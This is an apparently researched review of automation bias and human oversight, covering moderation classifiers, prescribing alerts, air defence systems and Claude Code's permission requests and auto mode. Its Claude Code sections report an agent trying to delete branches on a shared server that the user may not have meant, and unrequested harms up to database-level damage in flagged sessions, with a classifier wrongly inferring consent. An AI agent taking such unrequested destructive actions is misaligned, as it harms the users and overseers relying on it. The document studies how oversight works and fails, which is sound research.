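In one study, four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked through incidents in a future airspace where aircraft choose their own routes. In one incident, an aircraft lost radio contact just after reporting that it was starting to climb, as many other aircraft approached. One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft, but the others objected that this would overwhelm them. Requiring every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have sent the controllers too many messages. Taking over only the nearest aircraft would have left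 controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace. A general warning would have helped little, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. After discussing these options, the controllers decided not to intervene.

The timing limited what the controllers could do. Early on, nobody could tell which aircraft would be affected, so an intervention had to cover many of them. Later, the controllers would know which ones mattered, but would have time to instruct only a few and would have to control those much more tightly.

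This was an exploratory exercise with six people, static radar pictures and no time limit. It shows how experts reason about the dilemma, but not how often monitors step in too early or too late. The participants were also new to the rules, though Dekker and Woods think experience would help only slightly.

The dilemma is mild for a single post, since a moderator can read it and restore it without affecting anything else. It becomes serious when someone must decide whether to switch off the classifier. Suppose a classifier removes 2,000 posts an hour, and a faulty update raises the share removed wrongly from 5% to 15%. A monitor checks 40 removals an hour. Finding a wrong removal among the first ten is weak evidence of a fault, because a normal classifier would produce at least one 40% of the time. If the monitor waits for 80 checks and stops the classifier when at least eight removals are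 wrong, they will detect the fault about 93% of the time and stop a normal classifier about 5% of the time. But 80 checks take two hours, and in that time the faulty classifier wrongly removes about 400 more posts than usual.

Dekker and Woods point out that an automatic alarm would not remove this trade-off, because it only moves the decision into the machine, where someone still has to set a threshold that may be too low or too high. They would prefer a system that continually shows how much difficulty it is having, so the person can look into a problem before having to take over, but they did not test one.

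They also worry that monitors learn little from stepping in early, because they then can't see what would have happened otherwise. Platforms have an advantage over air traffic control because they can stop the classifier from removing posts but let it keep flagging them, and moderators can then check whether the flags are correct. In effect, the platform would switch from monitoring to approval while it investigates. This is less drastic than shutting the system down, so it is easier to justify on weak evidence.

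## Experiments that change the conditions of review

A platform can decide how many clicks a rejection takes, which reviewers it hires, how it pays them and what it tells them about the classifier. Researchers have varied most of these conditions, but nearly always in tasks where people judge a system's proposal or advice rather than monitor the system.

Better review conditions can reduce errors only to a limited extent. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies with a focus on healthcare and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. At that rate, people who get 30% of decisions wrong on their own would get about 38% wrong with bad advice. Removing the bias completely would only bring them back to 30%.

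### Extra work for rejecting a proposal

For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the US through the crowdworking site Prolific. Each participant saw ten tables from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as the company's emissions in 2020, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. This is an approval task, because participants accepted or rejected one proposal after another.

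The researchers varied three conditions independently, which made eight groups:

- **Correction:** half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- **Early accuracy:** the first three values were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest.
- **Pay:** half could win a bonus for being among the most accurate.

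Everyone then saw the same seven tables in random order, four with a wrong value and three with a correct one. Only these seven counted towards the results.

People who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong values, as the researchers had predicted, but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028), though this difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. For accuracy not to fall with this mix of values, the share of correct values rejected must have dropped by at least four points for every three-point rise in the share of wrong values accepted.

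In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have changed people's criterion for rejecting a value, not their ability to tell correct values from incorrect ones. Whether that is harmful depends on how serious each kind of error is. If a moderation tool required reviewers to give a written reason for every flag they rejected, they would probably approve more false flags, but they would also wrongly reject fewer correct ones. Beck and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by having one group judge the values and another correct the rejected ones.

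The kind of mistake mattered far more than the typing. Participants caught 82% of values with a slip such as two confused digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of values that broke one of the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. Only 21% accepted a correct value from BlackBerry's report, which they could confirm only if they knew two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity. No group read the tables without an AI's answer, so these errors may reflect how hard the tables were rather than how much people deferred to the AI.

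### Early experience of the system

Starting with three wrong values instead of three correct ones made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. This is surprising given the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which one early failure seems to have prevented most later errors. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

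The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Manzey's students received a run of correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, so those without an early failure had no reason to revise a good impression. In the emissions task, more than half of the later values were wrong, so a good impression would not have lasted long. Participants also had to notice the early errors to learn from them, and many were hard to notice.

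Showing a platform's new moderators a few of the classifier's mistakes may therefore do nothing unless someone tells them these are mistakes.

### Attitudes to AI

A week before the emissions task, Beck and colleagues asked six survey questions about AI and automation, and 1,230 of the respondents later did the task. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong values and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI, so a platform that recruits without asking about attitudes may get reviewers who lean towards accepting values.

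This result does not show that platforms should hire sceptics. The researchers could not assign people their attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may have made them more careful. Suspicion was also an advantage in this task, because four of the seven values were wrong and a participant who rejected everything would have done better than one who accepted everything.

Take two invented reviewers. The sceptic rejects 75% of wrong values and 30% of correct ones, and the enthusiast rejects 65% and 25%.

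| Share of values that are wrong | Sceptic's accuracy | Enthusiast's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 57%, as in the experiment | 73% | 69% |
| 5% | 70% | 75% |

When there are few errors to find, the sceptical reviewer's extra false rejections outweigh the extra catches. The sceptic still catches a larger share of the errors, so a platform that cares mostly about identifying false flags might prefer that reviewer.

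### Pay

The bonus had no consistent effect on accuracy, but the amount was small. The most accurate 10% of eligible participants received £0.75 on top of a fixed fee of £1.95, an average bonus of 7.5 pence per eligible participant. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may have been too low or seemed out of reach. They also suggest that people were already trying as hard as they could. A bonus also wouldn't help participants who didn't know the accounting rule that made a value wrong.

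The paper's review of earlier research on crowdworkers is equally inconclusive. Some experiments found that pay for performance increases engagement, and others found no effect. None of this research shows what would happen if a platform paid moderators for speed, which could easily matter more than a bonus for accuracy.

### Warnings about errors

Telling people that a system makes mistakes seems to make them check more, but it doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), 93 participants, most of them psychology students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants and participants had to pick the best five. The dashboard overrated two applicants for each job and underrated one, and participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' own pages. Participants made their own selections with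 the dashboard's advice, so they were neither approving its decisions in the strict sense nor monitoring it.

One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. In the first task, the warned group opened about 15 pages of detailed information, and the basic group opened eight. In the second task, the warned group spent 32 seconds reading applicants' answers to a chatbot, and the basic group spent 15. Only four of the 18 measures of checking differed significantly, by 0.55 to 0.67 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

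The warned group picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants in both tasks. The group with basic instructions picked 4.10 in the first task and 4.46 in the second, and neither difference between the groups was significant. The warning did make people more confident in their own decisions, which they rated 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.72 in the group with basic instructions. However, scores were so close to the maximum that the experiment left little room for a warning to improve accuracy.

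Skitka had more success by teaching students about automation bias, which reduced the number of wrong directives they followed by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The training explained how to avoid each kind of error, whereas the recruiters in Kupfer's study received a more general warning, so telling reviewers what to look for may help.

Instructions to check every alert did not prevent many errors in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, who conclude that attempts to counter automation bias have had little success. Kupfer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, planting errors in the system and pointing them out to anyone who overlooks them. This would give reviewers the feedback that a written warning lacks.

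### Accountability

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people who were held accountable for their overall performance checked an automated aid more and made better decisions. Other experiments have produced weaker evidence.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which they could follow wrong automated cues or miss problems the automation failed to report. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. The researchers found differences only when they later grouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, reports the same pattern. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors.

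These comparisons can't show that a sense of accountability causes careful checking, because a conscientious pilot would probably both feel more accountable and check more, whatever the airline said.

Kupfer and colleagues tested a notice similar to one a platform might give its moderators. Their third group read that EU data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, that the participants were therefore responsible for the selection, and that they would have to explain their reasoning. The notice made people feel more responsible (3.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 in the basic group), but they didn't check significantly more or choose significantly better applicants.

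One possible reason is that people in a laboratory already expect someone to judge their performance. Another is that accountability seems to help when people have to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they answer only for the result. A platform could therefore ask moderators to explain how they checked a sample of their approvals, rather than only counting how many were wrong. None of these experiments tested this over months of real work.

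### Workload and time pressure

Goddard and colleagues list workload, task complexity and time pressure among the factors that affect automation bias. The experimental results are less consistent, partly because "workload" can mean having other jobs to do, little time, or a single item that is hard to check.

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence and found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people were diagnosing a problem and had to do a lot of work to verify the system's answer. They disagreed with the many researchers who had concluded that the bias depends on multitasking, though having other jobs to do clearly mattered in the gauge-watching experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues.

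Their conclusion fits the emissions task, where participants caught most copying errors but few that required them to apply a definition. But harder cases and interruptions made no significant difference to automation bias in the prescribing experiment, perhaps because the easier cases already took enough effort to produce it.

The evidence on time pressure is also mixed. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed more problems when they had less time. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did not make errors more often under time pressure, but their errors seemed to become worse. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

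The reviews can't settle these disagreements. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant compared with a control group, and that researchers reported the bias in very different ways. Until experiments separately vary the number of items, the time for each item and the effort of checking, we can't tell which of the three a platform should change first.

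### Explanations and suggested answers

An explanation can help a reviewer see why a system is wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations led people to think longer about a decision when they disagreed with the model. The article also cites evidence that explanations can make serious errors harder to detect by making the output look more rigorous than it is. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

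Giving reviewers more detail doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In Kupfer's experiment, half of the recruiters saw a single score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The two groups chose about equally good applicants.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two most likely answers from the language model GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation, on 122 difficult questions where the model's confidence was low. The participants then gave their own answers, so they were neither approving flags nor monitoring a system.

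| Questions | Effect of showing the model's answers |
|---|---|
| All 122 | Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% |
| Model was right | Up 17.4 percentage points (p = 0.006) |
| Model was wrong | Up 5.3 percentage points (p = 0.213) |

The model alone scored 37.7%, about the same as people with its help. Xu and colleagues interpret the uneven gains as overreliance. Yet on average, people did no worse on the questions the model got wrong than they had without help. The suggestions didn't help people catch the model's errors, but these figures don't show that the suggestions caused many new errors. The average may still hide some harm, because the researchers also describe cases in which a wrong suggestion interrupted careful reasoning, and people tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was correct.

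In another condition, the model split each question into smaller ones, and people answered those on which it had the lowest confidence. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but made no difference on three sets of questions about deception. The smaller questions covered a conversation's topic, such as gardening, but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. A moderation tool could fail in the same way if its smaller questions covered whether a post mentions a weapon and names a person, but not whether the poster and that person are joking.

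### Judging before seeing the system's answer

Making people think before they see a suggestion is one of the more promising measures. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach, which they called cognitive forcing, with 199 participants. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

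Agudo and colleagues isolated the effect of when people receive advice in two experiments where participants judged criminal defendants. Some participants received advice from a supposed AI system before giving their judgement, and others received it afterwards. Wrong advice lowered accuracy more when it came first.

People who form an opinion first can still follow bad advice. Pesapane's radiologists changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one in about a third of the altered cases. Forming an opinion first also doesn't prevent people from using good advice. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes an exercise in which clinicians prescribed for 20 fictional patients, saw computer advice and could then change their minds. The advice improved their decisions in 13.1% of cases.

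The people doing the work may also benefit. Kupfer and colleagues cite an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which some people saw an automated ranking of job applicants before reading about them, and others read about the applicants first. Those who saw the ranking first were less satisfied with their decisions and felt less capable.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the automated result is harder to arrange in an approval queue than in a clinic. If the queue contains only flagged posts, moderators know the classifier flagged each one before they read it. A platform would have to mix in unflagged posts and hide which were which. Moderators would then spend part of their time on posts that probably needed no action, though reviewing them would also reveal some violations the classifier missed.

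### The same condition in different roles

None of these experiments changed the conditions of review for people monitoring actions a system had already taken. Some required people to notice faults without a prompt, which monitors also have to do when they can see more than the system's actions. The next table shows those results alongside results from approval and advice. A dash means that none of the experiments described here tested the condition in that role.

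| Condition | Judging a proposal or advice | Noticing a fault without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work to reject | More wrong values accepted, fewer correct ones rejected | – |
| Experience of the system's errors | No effect in the emissions task, fewer errors in the life-support task | More faults found when the software's reliability varied |
| Favourable attitude to AI | More wrong values accepted | – |
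| Bonus for accuracy | No consistent effect | – |
| Other tasks or interruptions | No significant effect of interruptions on prescribing | More faults missed with other tasks, no significant effect of interruptions |
| Making pilots accountable | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Teaching people about automation bias | Fewer wrong directives followed | No significant effect |
| Explanations | Mixed | – |
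| Judging first | Less influence from wrong advice in some experiments | – |

The teaching result is the clearest reason not to assume that a measure works in both roles. In the same flights, the same students followed fewer wrong directives after the training but missed just as many unannounced events. Only a wrong directive gives people a moment to recall what they learned.

Some of the gaps in the table have no obvious equivalent in the other role. Having to type a correction makes it harder to reject a proposal, while the closest equivalent for a monitor would be the effort of reversing an action. If restoring a post takes three screens and leaving it down takes none, a plausible prediction from the emissions experiment is that monitors will restore fewer posts, whether those posts were removed rightly or wrongly.

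### What changes with repeated use

These experiments are also very short compared with a moderator's job. Judging by the average times per table, participants in the emissions task spent about nine minutes on all ten tables. Beck and colleagues note that typing corrections might become more of a burden as a session goes on, which their experiment could not show.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, treat this as a problem of experimental design. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist human decisions and found that only 51 (18.6%) dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm. They propose measuring four effects at any given time:

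- **Immediate effect:** the difference between getting help for the first time and never having had it.
- **Habituation effect:** the difference between having had help all along and getting it for the first time.
- **Global effect:** the difference between having had help all along and never having had it.
- **Skilling effect:** the difference between losing help after having had it all along and never having had it.

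The first two add up to the third:

Global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose moderators without a classifier judge 85% of posts correctly. When they first get its flags, they judge 92% correctly, but after three months this falls to 88%. The immediate effect is +7 points, the habituation effect is −4 and the global effect is +3. A one-day experiment would find only the seven-point gain. If the classifier then broke down and these moderators scored 80% without it, the skilling effect would be −5 points, because moderators who had never used it score 85%.

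The habituation effect can be positive or negative. Moderators might become complacent or tire of alerts, but they might also learn which kinds of flags to doubt. An experiment that measures only the global effect doesn't show whether people get better or worse at using the tool over time.

In a common design, experimenters decide at random, for each item, whether to show the system's output. Each person then works both with and without help, and the help on earlier items can change how they handle later ones. If a moderator has stopped reading carefully because of the flags, they will also do worse on posts where the flags are hidden, and the comparison will overstate the classifier's usefulness.

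Wang and Baiocchi instead propose randomly assigning people to have the algorithm's help throughout, never have it, start using it at different times or lose it at different times. Comparing new and experienced users on the same day separates habituation from anything else that changed that day, such as a wave of unusual posts. The design needs enough people for all these groups and assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. A platform that retrains its classifier every week would have to stop retraining it during the experiment. Otherwise, the platform could not tell whether the moderators or the classifier had changed.

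## Records from deployed systems in medicine, defence and software

Records from real workplaces cover the months of routine use that experiments leave out. They usually show what people clicked, but not whether it was the right choice. Accident investigations do establish what people should have done, but only for a handful of disasters.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests, and thinks a rate that high means many of them click through by reflex. That may be right, but careful users would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad.

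An approval rate only limits how high the catch rate can be. If users reject 3% of requests, and a share q of all requests deserve rejection, then:

Highest possible catch rate = 3% / q

If 10% of requests were bad, users caught at most 30% of them. If 1% were bad, users could have caught anywhere from none to all of them, because the rejected requests may or may not have included the bad ones. Nobody knows what share of requests are bad in ordinary use. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the researchers could measure a catch rate only because they had planted the dangerous command.

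A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. If that figure is comparable to the later 97%, rejections have fallen from 7% to 3%. Growing fatigue could explain the drop, but so could a better model that proposes fewer bad commands.

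The 97% also excludes commands that ran without a request. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run unprompted. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. A product that nominally requires approval can therefore involve very little review. The people most tired of the requests are probably the most likely to have turned them off, so those who still see them may be more careful than average.

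Users treat plans very differently from individual commands. Claude Code can set out a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic says users can then review, edit and approve the whole plan at once. They reject 39% of these plans, so they don't accept everything the agent proposes. This may not mean they check plans more carefully than commands, because more plans may deserve rejection. A user might reject a plan because it leaves out a feature they want, whereas most commands are routine steps in work they have already asked for.

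Users also still need to check commands after approving a plan. Anthropic describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. The user could easily have approved a plan with the same wording. Olson and Sarter's pilots had a similar problem with clearances they had agreed to.

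### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at what went wrong in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had already flagged these sessions for review, and all were from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent did, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live service's database.

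When users approved actions manually, 6.3% of sessions contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, where a classifier checks the actions. Such harm was more common in manual sessions at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

Counting harm is much better than counting clicks, but these percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and serious harm occurred in 24 sessions of each. If the safety system flagged all of those, plus 357 harmless sessions in manual mode and 976 in auto mode, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic gives only the percentages, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from differences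 in how many harmless sessions were flagged.

Users also chose which mode to work in. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production systems. If users were already doing so that spring, manual sessions had more opportunities for production-level damage. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, because auto mode lets the agent work for longer stretches and so gives it more time to do harm in each session.

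The grading model is another source of error, since it had to judge whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Auto mode's classifier is bad at a similar judgement. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that had been let through and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. If the grading model makes the same mistake, the 2.4% leaves out some harms that users didn't request.

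Anthropic could fix some of this by randomly sampling sessions from both modes and having people grade some of them without knowing the mode. Because users choose their own mode, it would also have to assign the modes at random. Even then, the result would describe typical users, and Anthropic conceded in an earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

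### From approving actions to interrupting them

Many people rely less on manual approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median is about 45 seconds.

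Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. People seem to have changed roles, but the figures don't show that they monitor well. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, so they have little need to interrupt it. Interruptions should therefore rise when people turn approvals off, even if they pay no more attention than before.

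Experienced users run a larger share of their sessions without manual approval, and this alone could account for the whole increase in interruptions. Suppose people interrupted only in those sessions, and all sessions had the same number of turns. New users would then interrupt 25% of the turns in those sessions (5% divided by 20%), and experienced users about 22% (9% divided by 40%). The first assumption is extreme, since people surely interrupt in other sessions too, but it shows that the overall interruption rate could rise without users becoming more vigilant.

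Anthropic mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and new users started with approval because it was the default at the time. The study covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication in mid-February averaged about five a day. These "experienced" users may have differed from casual users from the beginning.

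Users interrupt the agent for several reasons, not only to correct mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent mid-turn in about 3% of turns. It is impossible to say whether that is too few without knowing how many turns needed correcting.

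Much of the checking seems to happen after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real coding sessions, reports that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working, but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, typically by asking for a correction once the turn was over. Checking afterwards is reasonable for code that can be rewritten, but it comes too late to prevent a deleted database or a leaked password.

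Human involvement also appears to be lower on harder tasks. Anthropic examined agents that other companies had built on its models and found some sign of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none. Complex tasks contain more steps, so approving each step becomes less practical.

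### Doctors who override prescribing alerts

In hospitals, the more common worry is that people reject too many flags. Doctors override most alerts from prescribing software about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports an average override rate of 79.8% for warnings about drug combinations, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

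Doctors who dismiss alerts and developers who approve commands may both be choosing the quickest way to get on with their work.

An override rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether the decisions were right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. In one of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney function alerts at nearly the same rate (77.4% and 78.0%), but reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

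Someone has to read the patients' records to learn which overrides were mistakes. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, did this for 382 alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse assessed whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

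| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode the alert | Reviewers could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid alert (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Invalid alert (354) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and nearly all of those overrides were justified. But they also overrode more than half of the valid alerts. Overall, 92.4% of their responses were appropriate, slightly less than the 92.7% a doctor would have scored by ignoring every alert.

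These doctors still followed 46% of the valid alerts, but at most 4% of the invalid ones. In signal detection terms, they could distinguish the two fairly well (a d′ of roughly 1.7 to 1.9) but wanted strong evidence before following an alert. Some of that reluctance makes sense when only 7% of alerts are valid. If following an invalid alert were as harmful as overriding a valid one, the best criterion, β*, would be about 13. It would be much lower if a missed warning could injure the patient and a needless change of prescription did little harm.

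The figures are rough because the reviewers didn't agree closely on which alerts were valid, and agreed even less on whether the doctors had responded appropriately. Park and colleagues also chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so a validity rate of 7% is not typical. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US government's healthcare research agency, cites a range of 8% to 83% across earlier studies. AHRQ has moderate confidence that override rates are high but very little confidence in any precise figure.

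The hospital's log made doctors appear to follow far more alerts than they did. It listed 182 of the 382 alerts as having led doctors to change their orders. When Park and colleagues read the records, they found that many doctors had entered the same prescription again within 48 hours, and that at least 155 of the 182 alerts had been overridden. An earlier study at the hospital, which relied on the log alone, had put the override rate at 61.9%. The new sample and a change of alert database may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

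Doctors' habit of overriding alerts is the usual explanation for why they ignore valid ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can make overriding automatic, so that doctors overlook alerts that could prevent harm. This is the loss of compliance that theory predicts when few flags are correct. Some patients probably suffer as a result. Only five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at adverse drug events, but all five linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in these events.

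But habit doesn't explain every override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about ibuprofen-type painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode only 37% of the alerts. The rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, with no sign of growing fatigue. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before and about 4% for everyone else. They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the more serious genetic problem. This selectivity suggests that many doctors read the alerts, although the figures don't show whether their decisions were right.

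The most direct remedy for this kind of failure is to remove the false flags. AHRQ describes a study that ran two commercial alert systems on the same patients. The system that used more information from each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts, missed fewer real problems and had a smaller share of false alarms. Doctors would have more reason to follow better alerts, but the study compared the systems' accuracy, not how doctors responded.

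### Patriot and AEGIS

Accident investigations can uncover reasons that are missing from a log, such as why a particular crew believed a wrong identification. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare two US air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. Both have a semi-automatic mode, which is close to approval because the system identifies threatening targets and a person decides whether to fire. They also have an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless the person monitoring it halts it.

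Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for Patriot, on the grounds that crews would have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills and left little room for judgement. The system had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews a reason to trust it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misidentified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people.

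Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic rather than automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target. Confirming such an attack is a commission error under approval. The crews could refuse, but the Army had prepared them to react quickly and trust the system, so the approval step gave little protection. Automation bias was not the only cause. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a series of human and technical failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission.

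The Navy gave people a larger role in AEGIS. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Nevertheless, in 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

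Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of bias against automation, but their account allows another interpretation, because the crew do not seem to have taken in what the system was showing them. Sailors can misread a display under stress without distrusting it. The crew's mistake resembles the "looking-but-not-seeing" of students in Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiments. Teaching crews to trust the system more would reduce distrust, but it would do little to stop them misreading the display.

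The two cases also can't show whether the Army's approach or the Navy's causes fewer errors. Investigators study the attacks that went wrong, and there is no matching count of the times an operator correctly refused a bad target or halted the system. The crews faced different threats, 15 years apart. The evidence about the Navy's attitude is also limited, because the training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote on the unreliability of AEGIS equipment dates from 1991 and can't show what the crew of the Vincennes had learned three years earlier.

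## Experiments on moderators who see automated flags

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned moderators either to approve flags or to monitor removals. In most experiments so far, people judged posts one at a time with an automated suggestion on the screen, which is much closer to approving flags than to monitoring removals. Most participants were crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, rather than professional moderators.

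### Professional moderators

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), a study published by Snap, the company behind Snapchat, measured how explanations affect the speed of real social media moderators. Structured explanations cut their decision time by 7.4%. Generic explanations had no effect on speed, and moderators often ignored them.

An explanation might speed up reviewing because it points the moderator to the offending phrase, or because it makes reading the post seem unnecessary. The first would probably raise the catch rate and the second would lower it, so the 7.4% gain in speed is not evidence for or against automation bias.

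*A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews*, by Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, describes a different kind of help, which Google tested on a large group of working reviewers. These reviewers check videos against hundreds of detailed policies, often without time to watch the whole video. Models trained on earlier reviews look for likely violations and show them to the reviewer as hints. The first version drew the models' scores as a graph along the video's timeline. The second marked specific segments, named the policy each one might break, and let the reviewer accept or reject each hint. The second version is therefore close to having a person approve each flag, although the reviewer still made a separate decision about the whole video.

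The reviewers came from a pool of 400 generalists and 150 experts, who had more experience. Two generalists and one expert reviewed each video independently, and the expert's decision counted as the right answer. With the first version of the hints, generalists found more of the violations than they did without hints, and were right more often when they said a video broke the rules. The second version improved both results further.

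The researchers had tuned the hints to find as many violations as possible while keeping at least 40% of the hints correct. Reviewers accepted only 35% of them. Suppose 60 of every 100 hints were wrong. Even if all 35 accepted hints were wrong, the reviewers would have rejected the other 25 wrong ones, a catch rate of 42%. That is well above the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, probably because wrong hints were so common.

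Deodhar and colleagues list automation bias as a risk of their tool, because reviewers who rely on hints may develop blind spots. The second version covered only 18 policies, so a reviewer who jumped from hint to hint could overlook violations of any other policy. Generalists still found more violations overall, so the hints helped them more than they distracted them, but nobody knows how much they missed between hints. Mistakes could also build up over time, because Google planned to retrain the models on reviewers' answers, and a wrong hint that a reviewer accepted would train the model to repeat the mistake.

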